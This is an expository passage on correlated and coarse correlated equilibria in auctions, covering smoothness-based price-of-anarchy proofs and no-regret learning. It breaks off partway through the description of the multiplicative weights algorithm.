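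A mediator who privately recommends an action to each player can give them higher payoffs than any lottery over Nash equilibria. In one of Aumann's examples, two players get 6 each if both cooperate. If one takes advantage of the other, she gets 7 and the other gets 2, and if both try, each gets 0. Each player also has a third action, which does worse here. The mediator chooses with equal probability among mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which one player takes advantage, then tells each player only her own action. A player told to cooperate thinks it equally likely that the other was told to cooperate or to take advantage, so obeying gives her 4 on average and taking advantage only 3.5. A player told to take advantage knows that the other will cooperate, so she obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. Each player's expected payoff is therefore 5, while no Nash equilibrium or lottery over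 Nash equilibria gives both players more than about 4.67.

Moulin and Vial weakened the condition further in 1978. As *Coarse Correlated Equilibria in an Abatement Game* (Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2014) describes the idea, the mediator asks each player to decide before the draw whether to commit to whatever the lottery assigns her or to choose her own strategy and learn nothing about the draw. D is a coarse correlated equilibrium if everyone prefers to commit. The condition is the same inequality as for mixed Nash equilibrium, E[u_i(b)] ≥ E[u_i(a′, b_−i)] for every fixed a′, except that D can be any joint distribution. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2026) describes obedience in a correlated equilibrium as an interim requirement, which a bidder checks after receiving her information, and coarse obedience as an ex ante requirement, which averages over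 all the information she might have received.

Moulin and Vial illustrated the difference with the following game. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives each player 3. Suppose the mediator instead picks one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. Committing gives each player (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. If the row player opts out while the column player commits, she gets 8/3 from Top, 8/3 from Middle and 1 from Bottom. The column player is in the same position, so both commit. If the row player could hear her recommendation before deciding whether to commit, she would disobey "Bottom", because she would know that the column player was about to play Right, and Top would then give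 her 4 while Bottom would give her 2.

The coarse condition predates Moulin and Vial's paper. It goes back to Hannan's 1957 work on repeated play, in which a player compares her record with what one fixed action would have earned, and many authors call the set of these equilibria the "Hannan set". The name "coarse correlated equilibrium" comes from a 2004 book by Young. Repeated play is also the main reason to expect such equilibria in auctions. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* that bidders who use no-regret learning algorithms need not reach a Nash equilibrium, even in a first-price auction with known values.

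### Why each concept contains the one before

Every pure Nash equilibrium is also a mixed Nash equilibrium, because a fixed bid is a random bid that takes one value with probability 1, and fixed bids are independent.

Every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Let U_i(a) be bidder *i*'s expected utility from bidding *a* against the others' random bids. As in the all-pay auction, every bid she uses is a best reply, since otherwise she would switch to a better one. Suppose a mediator draws her bid and announces it to her. Because the bids are independent, she learns nothing about the others' bids from hearing *a*, so *a* is still a best reply. In the inequality for correlated equilibrium, the left-hand side is, by independence, the probability of *a* times U_i(a) − U_i(a′), which cannot be negative.

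Every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a bid a′ that doesn't improve bidder i's expected utility after any recommendation doesn't improve it on average. For a fixed a′, summing the correlated equilibrium inequalities over all recommendations *a* gives E[u_i(b)] − E[u_i(a′, b_−i)] ≥ 0, which is the coarse condition.

The converse fails because a sum can be non-negative when some of its terms are negative. In Moulin and Vial's game, the row player would lose 6 by switching to Top when the recommendation is Middle and gain 2 when it is Bottom. If she must commit to Top before seeing the recommendation, she has to accept both the loss and the gain. Such an example needs at least three actions. With only two actions, *a* and a′, deviating to a′ changes nothing when the recommendation is a′, so the sum has a single term and the two conditions are the same.

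The other two inclusions are also strict. The all-pay auction has a mixed equilibrium but no pure one, and the coin toss between prices 1 and 2 is a correlated equilibrium with dependent bids. Roughgarden gives a small game with a separate example of each of the four kinds, in which four players choose among six shared resources.

In a correlated equilibrium, unlike a mixed Nash equilibrium, the bids need not be independent. A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker still, because it may leave a bidder with a profitable deviation that depends on the recommended bid. If the bids in a coarse correlated equilibrium are independent, its defining inequality is the same as that of a mixed Nash equilibrium. The mixed Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the coarse correlated equilibria with independent bids, and all the additional outcomes that the wider concepts allow come from correlation.

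### Two bidders who always bid the same

In a first-price auction, this additional room can cost the seller most of the revenue. Feldman and colleagues take two bidders who both value the item at 1. The mediator draws a number *x*, both bid *x*, and each wins half the time at every price. The probability that the number is at most *x* is

F(x) = (1/e)/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

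Both bid 0 with probability F(0) = 1/e, or about 37% of the time. The seller's revenue is the average of *x*:

∫ (1 − F(x)) dx = (1 − 1/e) − 1/e = 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.264,

with the integral running from 0 to 1 − 1/e. The item always goes to someone who values it at 1, so welfare is 1 and the bidders share the remaining 2/e equally. Each has expected utility 1/e ≈ 0.368.

Suppose that one bidder refuses to commit and chooses a fixed bid *y* instead. She wins whenever the common number is below *y*, so her expected payoff is F(y)(1 − y) = 1/e for every 0 < *y* ≤ 1 − 1/e, which is no more than she gets by obeying. A bid of 0 can at best tie, and earns half as much. A bid above 1 − 1/e always wins but leaves her less than 1/e. She therefore cannot gain from any fixed bid, and D is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

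This coarse correlated equilibrium is not a correlated equilibrium. A bidder whose recommendation is 0.30 knows that the other bidder will also bid 0.30. If she obeys, she wins half the time and her expected utility is 0.35, but if she bids 0.31, she wins for certain and gets 0.69. Bidding slightly more than recommended is profitable after every recommendation, and a bidder who always does so earns almost 2/e, twice her equilibrium utility. A bidder who must commit to a bid before seeing her recommendation cannot do this, because a fixed bid of 0.31 overpays when the common bid is 0 and loses when it is 0.60.

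No coarse correlated equilibrium between these two bidders brings in less. Let R be the revenue, and let α be the utility of whichever bidder has less, so that 2α ≤ 1 − R. Let F now be the distribution of the winning price in an arbitrary coarse correlated equilibrium. A fixed bid just above *x* beats the rival at least as often as the winning price is at most *x*, so the coarse condition requires F(x)(1 − x) ≤ α. Prices are lowest when this holds with equality, which gives

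R ≥ 1 − α + α ln α.

Together with R ≤ 1 − 2α, this implies ln α ≤ −1, so α is at most 1/e. The lower bound on R falls as α rises, and at α = 1/e it equals 1 − 2/e. Feldman and colleagues extend the result to any number of bidders with any values, showing that revenue is at least 1 − 2/e of the second-highest value. With *n* bidders of equal value, the lowest possible revenue is 1 − n/e^(n−1) of that value, which rises from about 59% for three bidders to 91% for five.

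A result of Zhang's explains why the worst example has identical bids. When all bidders have the same value for the item, whether or not they know it, any coarse correlated equilibrium can be turned into one with identical bids and no more revenue. The construction picks a bidder at random and has everyone bid the highest bid among her rivals. The price cannot rise, because the highest rival bid is never above the highest bid overall. A bidder's profit from a fixed deviation depends on her rivals' bids only through the highest one, so the profit from deviating, averaged over the bidders, stays the same. Because the price does not rise, the bidders' average utility from obeying does not fall, and with identical bids and fair ties everyone gets that average.

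With correlated equilibrium, the seller's losses disappear. Feldman and colleagues prove that the price in a single-item first-price auction is then never below the second-highest value. Their proof refines the move from 0.30 to 0.31. Suppose the lowest price that occurs, p*, were below the second-highest value, and let *p* be a price slightly above p*. When the item sells for less than *p*, at least one of the two bidders with the highest values wins no more than half the time. Suppose she bids slightly above *p* whenever her recommended bid is *p* or less, and otherwise follows the recommendation. She then wins every sale that was below *p*, and on the ones she was already winning she pays at most slightly more than p − p* extra. If *p* is close enough to p*, she gains, so D was not a correlated equilibrium.

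So every correlated equilibrium of this auction has the same winners and payments as some lottery over pure equilibria. In the example with two values of 1, the price in a correlated equilibrium is always 1 and both bidders have zero utility. The whole drop in expected revenue from 1 to 0.264 comes with the step from correlated to coarse correlated equilibrium, the last in the chain. Only the seller loses in this example, but with unequal values a coarse correlated equilibrium can also give the item to the bidder with the lower value.

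### Existence and linear constraints

When each bidder has finitely many possible bids, Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium, which by the inclusions is also a correlated and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hart and Schmeidler, in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, gave an elementary proof that correlated equilibria exist without using Nash's theorem, and lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) simplify the proof for coarse correlated equilibria.

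In the following game, a mediator picks a combination of bids b, and an objector picks a bidder *i* and an alternative bid a′. The mediator pays the objector u_i(a′, b_−i) − u_i(b), the amount this bidder would gain by switching. A coarse correlated equilibrium is exactly a random strategy for the mediator against which no objection earns a positive amount on average. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the mediator has such a strategy if she can answer every random strategy of the objector that she knows in advance. She can do so by drawing each bidder's bid independently from the distribution of alternative bids that the objector uses for that bidder. Replacing a bidder's bid with the objector's alternative then swaps one draw for another from the same distribution, so the average gain is 0.

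Hart and Schmeidler also extend their existence result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium at all.

The proof works because, in a finite auction, the utilities are fixed and each equilibrium condition is a linear inequality in the probabilities in D. The correlated equilibria therefore form a convex polytope, as do the coarse correlated equilibria, and averaging two equilibria of either kind gives another of the same kind. The mixed Nash equilibria need not form a convex set, because independence requires each joint probability to be a product of the players' individual probabilities. For example, the coin toss between prices 1 and 2 averages two Nash equilibria but is not a Nash equilibrium.

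Linear constraints make small cases easy to compute. Suppose two bidders can each bid any whole number of cents from 0 to 100. D then consists of 10,201 probabilities. The coarse conditions are 202 inequalities, one for each bidder and fixed bid, and the correlated conditions are 20,200, one for each bidder and ordered pair of different bids. Expected welfare and revenue are also linear in D, so a linear program can find the worst equilibrium of either kind. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, note that the size of the program is polynomial in the size of the game's full payoff table, whereas computing even an approximate Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

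In larger auctions, the payoff table is too large to write out. With ten bidders and the same bids, it has about 10²⁰ entries. In *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden find correlated equilibria in polynomial time without writing out the table, for many games that have a short description.

### The effect on worst-case ratios

For any auction that has equilibria of every kind, the inclusions put the worst-case ratios in order:

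pure ≥ mixed ≥ correlated ≥ coarse correlated,

where each term stands for the price of anarchy under that concept. A guarantee that holds for all coarse correlated equilibria holds for the other three kinds too, without a separate proof. Bad examples travel in the opposite direction. The mixed equilibria of the all-pay auction that reach only about 0.844 of the optimum are also coarse correlated equilibria, so no guarantee for coarse correlated equilibria of that auction can exceed 0.844.

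A larger set can also contain better outcomes, which is what interested Moulin and Vial. Moulin and colleagues study two countries that each decide how much pollution to cut. The only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, which in their numerical example gives the countries a total payoff of 0.2200 out of a possible 0.2222. The best coarse correlated equilibrium gives 0.2211, which closes about half of that gap. A mediator who can choose the equilibrium benefits from the wider concept, but a worst-case guarantee must also cover the equilibrium with 26% of the revenue.

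Wider equilibrium concepts also have fewer properties that a proof can use. The calculations for the all-pay auction and the AND-OR game relied on best replies, but in a coarse correlated equilibrium a recommended bid can be a poor reply to the others' bids, as 0.30 is against 0.30. The definition guarantees only that each bidder's average utility is at least what any single fixed bid would earn against the others' bids. A welfare bound for coarse correlated equilibria therefore has to use, for each bidder, a well-chosen fixed bid or a random one drawn without knowledge of the recommendations.

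## The smoothness argument and why it covers every coarse correlated equilibrium

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each bidder does at least as well on average as she would with any one fixed bid. We can therefore bound welfare by picking a bid for each bidder and showing that what each would earn by switching to it alone, summed over bidders and added to the auction's revenue, is a large share of the optimal welfare. In a first-price auction for one item, setting each of these bids to half the bidder's value guarantees at least half of the optimal welfare.

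### Bidding half of one's value

Let b be any combination of bids and p(b) the highest of them, which is the price. Suppose bidder *i*, whose value is v_i, bids v_i/2 instead while the others keep their bids. The argument of Roughgarden and colleagues starts from the inequality

u_i(v_i/2, b_−i) ≥ v_i/2 − p(b).

If she wins, she keeps half her value, which is at least the right-hand side. If she loses, her utility is 0. In that case someone else has bid at least v_i/2, so p(b) is at least v_i/2 and the right-hand side is at most 0.

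Bob values the item at 2 and considers bidding 1. If Alice bids 0.80, he wins and gains 1. If Alice bids 1.50, he gets nothing, but the price was already at least 1.50. So either Bob gains a lot by deviating or the seller collects a lot, and the seller's revenue also counts toward welfare.

Now add up the utilities from these deviations. The bidder with the highest value gets at least Opt/2 − p(b), because her value is the optimal welfare Opt. Every other bidder gets at least 0, since she either loses or pays less than the item is worth to her. So

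Σ u_i(v_i/2, b_−i) ≥ Opt/2 − p(b).

For every combination of bids, the utilities that bidders would get by each switching alone to a bid of half her value sum to at least Opt/2 minus the price. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each bidder's expected utility is at least what she would expect from always bidding half her value. The bidders' total expected utility is therefore at least Opt/2 minus the expected price. Adding the expected price, which is the seller's revenue, gives expected welfare of at least Opt/2.

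### From one half to 1 − 1/e

Bidding half her value often earns a bidder more than the inequality requires. If the item is worth 100 to her and the highest rival bid is 40, she gains 50, although the proof needs only 10. If the highest rival bid is 55, she gains nothing. A random bid can spread this excess more evenly over the possible rival bids.

Suppose she draws her bid *x* from a distribution with density f(x), and let *t* be the highest rival bid. She wins when *x* is above *t*, so she expects the integral of (v − x) f(x) over all *x* above *t*. The proof needs this payoff to fall by no more than 1 when *t* rises by 1. It falls at exactly that rate if (v − x) f(x) = 1, which gives the density f(x) = 1/(v − x). The probabilities must add up to 1, and since

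∫ dx/(v − x) from 0 to c = ln(v/(v − c)),

the bids run from 0 to c = (1 − 1/e)v. Against any *t* in this range, her expected utility is

∫ (v − x) · 1/(v − x) dx from t to (1 − 1/e)v = (1 − 1/e)v − t.

If *t* is above the range of her bid, she never wins and her utility is 0, while (1 − 1/e)v − *t* is negative. The price p(b) is at least *t*, so her utility is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p(b). In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) have the bidder with the highest value deviate to this bid and everyone else deviate to 0. The sum of the deviation utilities is then at least (1 − 1/e)Opt − p(b), and the rest of the argument is the same as before. Every coarse correlated equilibrium of the first-price auction therefore has at least 63% of the optimal welfare.

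For an item worth 100, the random bid lies between 0 and 63.2 and averages 36.8. Against a rival bid of 20, it earns 43.2 on average, less than the 50 that a fixed bid of 50 would earn. Against a rival bid of 55, it earns 8.2 on average, while the fixed bid earns nothing.

No other random bid gives a better guarantee of this form. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) describes the problem as a zero-sum game between the bidder and the bids she faces, with value 1 − 1/e. The rival's best strategy in that game is the bid distribution from the earlier equilibrium in which two bidders with value 1 always bid the same number. Against that distribution, no fixed bid earns more than 1/e ≈ 0.368, and the average rival bid is 1 − 2/e ≈ 0.264. If some random bid guaranteed λ − *t* against every *t*, its average payoff here would be at least λ − 0.264, so λ cannot exceed 0.368 + 0.264 =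 0.632. Equilibrium welfare can also be as low as the guarantee, since Feldman and colleagues cite a coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-bidder first-price auction with welfare exactly 1 − 1/e.

### Smooth auctions

Syrgkanis and Tardos turned the pattern of these proofs into a definition, building on the smooth games of Roughgarden. In the version that Roughgarden and colleagues use, an auction is (λ, μ)-smooth, for numbers λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 1, if the following holds. For all possible values of the bidders, there is a deviation a_i* for each bidder, fixed or random, such that for every combination of bids b

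Σ u_i(a_i*, b_−i) ≥ λ Opt − μ R(b),

where R(b) is the revenue. The sum on the left does not describe a single outcome of the auction, because in each term one bidder deviates alone while all the others keep their bids in b. The deviations may depend on everyone's values but not on b. The half-value bid shows that the first-price auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth, and the random bid shows that it is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth.

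The number λ measures the share of the optimum that the deviations guarantee, and μ measures how heavily the proof relies on the revenue. An auction needs a large μ when a high price for a few bidders shuts out many others. In Hartline's example, an auctioneer sells *m* items to bidders who each want one particular bundle and name a price for it. The auctioneer accepts the compatible bids with the highest total, and the winners pay their bids. Each of *m* small bidders values a different item at 1, and each of two large bidders values the full set at 1. If the large bidders bid 1 and the small bidders bid 0, one large bidder wins and welfare is 1, while the optimum is *m*.

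A small bidder who deviates alone has to bid 1 to get her item, which leaves her with zero utility, and the large bidders cannot gain either. The left-hand side of the smoothness inequality is therefore at most 0, while the right-hand side is λm − μ, so λ/μ is at most 1/m. The bids are also a pure Nash equilibrium, so the weak guarantee reflects a real loss in welfare. Together the small bidders could outbid the large ones by offering slightly more than 1/m each, but the equilibrium conditions cover only deviations by a single bidder.

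The second-price auction is not smooth for any positive λ. Suppose Bob values the item at 2 and bids 0, while Alice values it at a tiny amount δ > 0 and bids 3. The revenue is 0. No bid gives Bob positive utility, since he would have to pay 3 to win, and no bid gives Alice utility above δ. The smoothness inequality then requires 2λ ≤ δ for every δ > 0, so λ cannot be positive.

Syrgkanis and Tardos handle such auctions by assuming no overbidding and adding a term for what the winners declared they would pay. Suppose there is one item, and the bidder with the highest value deviates from b to bidding her value. Her utility is then at least Opt minus the winning bid in b. Without overbidding, that bid is at most the winner's value, which is the welfare W(b). In equilibrium, total expected utility is therefore at least Opt minus expected welfare. Since welfare is at least total utility, expected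 welfare is at least Opt/2.

### The proof for coarse correlated equilibria

If an auction is (λ, μ)-smooth, every coarse correlated equilibrium has expected welfare of at least λ/μ times the optimum. Let D be such an equilibrium, and let E denote the average over bids b drawn from D.

1. E[W(b)] = Σ E[u_i(b)] + E[R(b)]. Welfare is the sum of the bidders' utilities and the revenue.
2. Σ E[u_i(b)] ≥ Σ E[u_i(a_i*, b_−i)]. **This is the equilibrium condition**, applied once to each bidder.
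3. Σ E[u_i(a_i*, b_−i)] = E[Σ u_i(a_i*, b_−i)]. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the bids are correlated.
4. E[Σ u_i(a_i*, b_−i)] ≥ λ Opt − μ E[R(b)]. The smoothness inequality holds for every b that D can produce, so it holds on average.

Together these steps give

E[W(b)] ≥ λ Opt − (μ − 1) E[R(b)].

If μ = 1, the revenue drops out and the proof is complete. If μ > 1, we use the fact that each bidder can stay out of the auction and get 0. No bidder's expected utility in equilibrium is therefore negative, so expected revenue is at most expected welfare. Replacing E[R(b)] with E[W(b)] and rearranging gives E[W(b)] ≥ (λ/μ) Opt. The revenue bound uses the equilibrium condition a second time, again with an action that a bidder can choose in advance.

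Step 2 compares a bidder's equilibrium utility with what she would earn from a single alternative a_i*, which she can commit to before she learns anything about the draw of b. The coarse condition covers exactly such deviations. If a_i* is random, she draws it independently of b, so its expected payoff is an average over fixed bids, none of which beats her equilibrium utility. Mixed Nash and correlated equilibria satisfy many more inequalities, but the proof doesn't use the extra ones.

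The original definition by Syrgkanis and Tardos also lets a bidder's deviation depend on her own current bid. They wanted to cover sequential auctions, in which a bidder may have to follow her old plan until the right moment to deviate. But a bidder can use such a deviation only after seeing her recommended bid, so their theorem extends only as far as correlated equilibria. They note that it also holds for coarse correlated equilibria when the deviation does not depend on the bidder's own bid, as in all the examples above. Deviations can depend on the other bidders' values if everyone knows those values. If values are private, a bidder can instead sample hypothetical values for her rivals, a technique from the analysis of Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

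### Deviations that react to the others' bids

In a pure Nash equilibrium, rivals' bids are fixed, so the bidder with the highest value has a stronger deviation, which is to bid just above the current price p(b). She then wins for certain and gets Opt − p(b), up to an arbitrarily small amount. Every other bidder's deviation is to bid 0, so the deviation utilities sum to Opt − p(b), which looks like smoothness with λ = μ = 1. Adding the revenue gives full efficiency. In simultaneous first-price auctions, pure equilibria are also fully efficient, by the same argument with each bidder deviating to outbid the price on every item of her optimal bundle.

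Step 2 fails when bids are random, because "bid just above the price" is then a different bid for each draw of b, and a bidder who has to choose before the draw cannot carry it out. In the equilibrium with two identical bids, always outbidding the price would earn a bidder twice her equilibrium utility, so the inequality that the proof needs is false.

A better proof cannot restore full efficiency, because the mixed equilibrium of the AND-OR game achieves only 0.845 of the optimum. Roughgarden describes the same obstacle in network formation games, in which players choose which links to build. The pure equilibria have good bounds, but the proofs use deviations that depend on the links the other players have built. In most of these models, the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is worse than the worst pure one.

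Roughgarden and colleagues therefore sort proofs by what the deviation depends on. To outbid the price, a bidder must know the others' bids, and the resulting bound covers only pure equilibria. A deviation that uses only the values also works against random bids, but it lowers λ from 1 to 0.63 in the first-price auction. Bidding half of one's value requires even less information, because a bidder needs to know only her own value.

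### All-pay auctions

The all-pay auction has no pure equilibrium when the bidders' values are 1 and 1/2, yet an argument about fixed bids gives it a welfare guarantee. Let bidder 1 have the highest value v_1, and let *t* be the highest bid among the others. Bidder 1 deviates to a bid drawn uniformly between 0 and v_1, and everyone else deviates to 0. If *t* is at most v_1, bidder 1 wins with probability (v_1 − t)/v_1. She pays v_1/2 on average whether she wins or not, so she expects

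v_1 · (v_1 − t)/v_1 − v_1/2 = v_1/2 − t.

If *t* is above v_1, she loses v_1/2 on average, which is still more than v_1/2 − t. The others pay nothing and get at least 0. All bidders pay their bids, so the revenue R(b) is at least *t*, and

Σ u_i(a_i*, b_−i) ≥ Opt/2 − R(b).

The all-pay auction is therefore (1/2, 1)-smooth, so every coarse correlated equilibrium, including every mixed Nash equilibrium, has at least half of the optimal welfare. This bound holds even though no combination of fixed bids is an equilibrium, because the smoothness inequality applies to arbitrary bids. In Roughgarden's view, this explains why researchers could prove bounds for games that often have no pure equilibria. Their proofs also covered broader equilibrium concepts, for which equilibria exist.

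The bound is far from tight in the mixed equilibrium with values 1 and 1/2, where welfare is 0.875. The strong bidder's utility is 1/2, but the deviation would earn her only 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, because the weak bidder bids 1/8 on average. The proof also subtracts the whole revenue of 3/8, although two thirds of it comes from the strong bidder's own bids, which don't affect her payoff from deviating. Step 4 therefore replaces a deviation payoff of 3/8 with the lower bound 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8.

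No other random bid can guarantee more than v_1/2 − *t* against every highest rival bid *t*. If *t* is uniform between 0 and v_1, a bid of *y* wins with probability y/v_1 and earns v_1 · y/v_1 − y = 0 for any *y* up to v_1. Since *t* averages v_1/2, a better guarantee would require a positive expected payoff. Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang proved their tight bound of 0.844 for mixed equilibria from a complete description of those equilibria, which a smoothness proof does not use.

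A smoothness bound can be weaker than an older bound that covers fewer cases. Syrgkanis and Tardos show that a well-studied game for allocating bandwidth is (2 − √3, 1)-smooth, which guarantees about 27% of the optimum. The original analysis of that game established a higher guarantee, but the smoothness bound also holds for learning players and for private values.

### Approximate equilibria

Real bidders rarely satisfy an equilibrium condition exactly. Suppose that each of *n* bidders could gain up to ε on average by switching to her best fixed bid. This amount is her regret. Step 2 then loses at most ε for each bidder, and with μ = 1 the rest of the proof gives

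E[W(b)] ≥ λ Opt − nε.

With a larger μ, a bidder's expected utility can be as low as −ε, so the revenue can exceed the welfare by up to nε. Carrying both errors through the proof gives E[W(b)] ≥ (λ/μ) Opt − nε, so the loss is still at most nε.

For example, ten bidders with a regret of at most 0.20 each, in a first-price auction for an item worth 100 to one of them, achieve welfare of at least 63.2 − 2 = 61.2. With a thousand such bidders, nε would be 200 and the bound would guarantee nothing. The true error term is the sum of the individual regrets, and *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) writes it this way for smooth games. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) accordingly allows each player a regret of only ε/n, which keeps the total at ε.

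Suppose nobody bids above her value in a single-item first-price auction. Then no bidder can have negative utility, so the proof needs the equilibrium condition only for the bidder with the highest value. Regret therefore lowers the welfare bound by at most that bidder's own regret, however many rivals she has.

Roughgarden measures the error in relative terms instead. If every bidder gets at least a share 1 − ε of what her best fixed bid would earn, step 2 keeps that share of the deviation utilities, and for μ = 1 the guarantee becomes (1 − ε)λ. If every bidder in a first-price auction earns at least 90% of what her best fixed bid would earn, welfare is at least about 57% of the optimum. For simultaneous second-price auctions with submodular bidders who do not overbid, the guarantee is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is 0.5 for exact equilibria and 0.47 for ε = 0.1. In both cases, a small departure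 from equilibrium lowers the guarantee only slightly.

### What "robust" means

"Robust price of anarchy" is Roughgarden's term for the best ratio that a smoothness argument can prove. It is robust to assumptions about behaviour, since the same bound covers pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria and weakens gradually when bidders only come close to one of them. Hartline also uses "robust" for guarantees that hold regardless of the distribution of values, what bidders know about one another, and which equilibrium they play.

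The welfare guarantee does not hold for every combination of bids, although the smoothness inequality does. If Alice values the item at 1 and bids 1.50 while Bob bids 1, half of the welfare is lost, and if her value were close to 0, almost all of it would be. Step 2 rules out such play only if it persists, because Bob would then gain by always bidding 1.51. The theorem does not address whether bidders learn to bid with low regret, or how quickly.

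A welfare guarantee also gives little information about who benefits. The equilibrium with identical bids has optimal welfare, yet the seller receives only 26% of the item's value. Step 1 relies on quasi-linear utility, so robustness does not extend to bidders who care about risk or have limited budgets.

### Where the method gives away too much

Step 2 uses the equilibrium conditions only through their sum. The proof would go through for any distribution D that satisfies

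Σ E[u_i(b)] ≥ Σ E[u_i(a_i*, b_−i)],

even if some bidders would much rather deviate, as long as others are better off by at least as much. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, call such a distribution an average coarse correlated equilibrium.

This condition is weaker than coarse correlated equilibrium, as an example from a first-price auction shows. Alice values the item at 1, Bob values it at 0, and ties go to Bob. Alice always bids 0. Bob stays away half the time and bids 1/2 the other half, winning whenever he bids. Alice's expected utility is 1/2 and Bob's is −1/4, for a total of 1/4. If Alice instead always bid half her value, she would earn 1/4, and if Bob always bid half of his, he would earn 0. These utilities also total 1/4, so the half-value proof applies, and the welfare is exactly the 1/2 that it guarantees. But this is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because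 Bob would do better by always staying away.

Nadav and Roughgarden prove that, in every game where players minimise costs, the best bound that any choice of λ and μ can prove equals the worst ratio over all average coarse correlated equilibria. Smoothness bounds therefore cover more equilibria than their users usually want. If the worst average equilibrium is worse than the worst coarse correlated one, no choice of λ and μ can prove a tight bound for coarse correlated equilibria. Nadav and Roughgarden note that their results carry over to games with payoffs.

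Their proof uses linear programming duality. Finding the worst distribution is a linear program whose variables are the probabilities of the outcomes, with a single constraint for the averaged equilibrium condition. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value, in which each constraint of the original becomes a variable, or weight. Here, solving the dual means finding the best λ and μ. *Game Efficiency through Linear Programming Duality* (2017) uses the easier half of duality, which is that any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid bound. The smoothness inequality makes a particular solution feasible.

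The dual also suggests a sharper method, which is to give players different weights. A coarse correlated equilibrium satisfies a separate condition for each player, so its program has one constraint per player and the dual has one weight per player. A smoothness proof must give all players the same weight. Nadav and Roughgarden give an example with two jobs choosing between two machines, where unequal weights yield a strictly better bound, and changing one of the delays can make the gap arbitrarily large. Unequal weights don't improve the bound if the players are interchangeable.

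Roughgarden proves that in congestion games, where players share resources that become slower or more expensive with use, the best smoothness bound for any given set of cost functions equals the worst ratio among pure Nash equilibria. In auctions, the smoothness bound can be far below the worst pure Nash ratio. For a single-item first-price auction the bound is 0.63, which is exact for coarse correlated equilibria, but every correlated equilibrium of the same auction, including every pure Nash equilibrium, is fully efficient.

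Budgets cause a different failure, because a bidder may be unable to afford the deviation. Suppose a bidder values an item at 100 but can spend only 30 on average. If she always bids 50 and wins, she exceeds her budget. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, let her make the deviating bid with some probability and stay out otherwise. If that probability is 0.3, she spends at most 15 on average, and even a bid that cost her the full 100 would keep her average spending within 30. The deviation now secures a share of 30 instead of a share of 100. They therefore replace welfare with liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's expected value only up to her budget.

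Their proofs then do more than add up the inequalities. They track a few averages for each bidder, such as her value and her payment in equilibrium, and use a linear program to find the worst combination that the equilibrium conditions allow. For simultaneous first-price auctions with XOS bidders, this gives a bound of 0.457 of the optimal liquid welfare, which earlier work had also reached. For simultaneous all-pay auctions with subadditive bidders, it gives 1/3. Both bounds are tight for coarse correlated equilibria.

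## Learning bidders and the computation of equilibria

The welfare guarantee for smooth auctions holds, up to a small error, whenever no bidder could have gained much by always making the same bid. In a repeated auction, bidders can meet this condition with simple algorithms that require no information about rivals' values. In single-item auctions, bidders can therefore reach coarse correlated equilibria with little computation, whereas Nash and Bayes-Nash equilibria are often too hard to compute.

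### Regret and the record of play

Suppose the same bidders, with fixed values, play the same auction T times, and let b^t be the bids in round *t*. The regret of bidder *i* is

R_i(T) = max over *a* of Σ u_i(a, b^t_−i) − Σ u_i(b^t),

where both sums run over the rounds. It is the gap between what her best single bid would have earned against the bids her rivals actually made and what she did earn. The comparison ignores how the rivals would have reacted to a different bid. A bidder has no regret in the long run if R_i(T)/T falls to 0 or below as T grows.

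Now let D_T be the record of play, which gives each combination of bids a probability equal to its share of the T rounds. An average over D_T is an average over rounds, so for every bidder and every fixed bid a′

E[u_i(a′, b_−i)] − E[u_i(b)] = (1/T) Σ [u_i(a′, b^t_−i) − u_i(b^t)] ≤ R_i(T)/T.

The left-hand side is the gain that cannot be positive in a coarse correlated equilibrium. If no bidder's average regret exceeds ε, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε.

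With finitely many bids, the record also gets arbitrarily close to the set of exact coarse correlated equilibria. Distributions over finitely many outcomes form a closed and bounded set, so any infinite sequence of records has a subsequence that converges. Expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the inequalities carry over to the limit, where the regret term is 0, and the limit is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium. Therefore, for any δ > 0, only finitely many records can be at least δ away from the set.

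The proof concerns the whole record of bids. Bids in individual rounds may cycle forever, and the record itself may drift from one coarse correlated equilibrium towards another.

*Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi, Ligett and Roth, 2008) was the first paper to bound welfare assuming only that players have low regret, rather than that they reach a Nash equilibrium. It showed that in several classes of games the worst-case ratio is the same under either assumption. The low-regret assumption also has some empirical support. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) reports that studies of large advertising auctions have found bids largely consistent with no-regret learning.

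### Multiplicative weights

The standard no-regret algorithm keeps a weight for every possible bid and raises the weights of bids that would have done well:

1. Give every bid a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose a bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out what each bid would have earned against the rivals' actual bids, including the bids not chosen.
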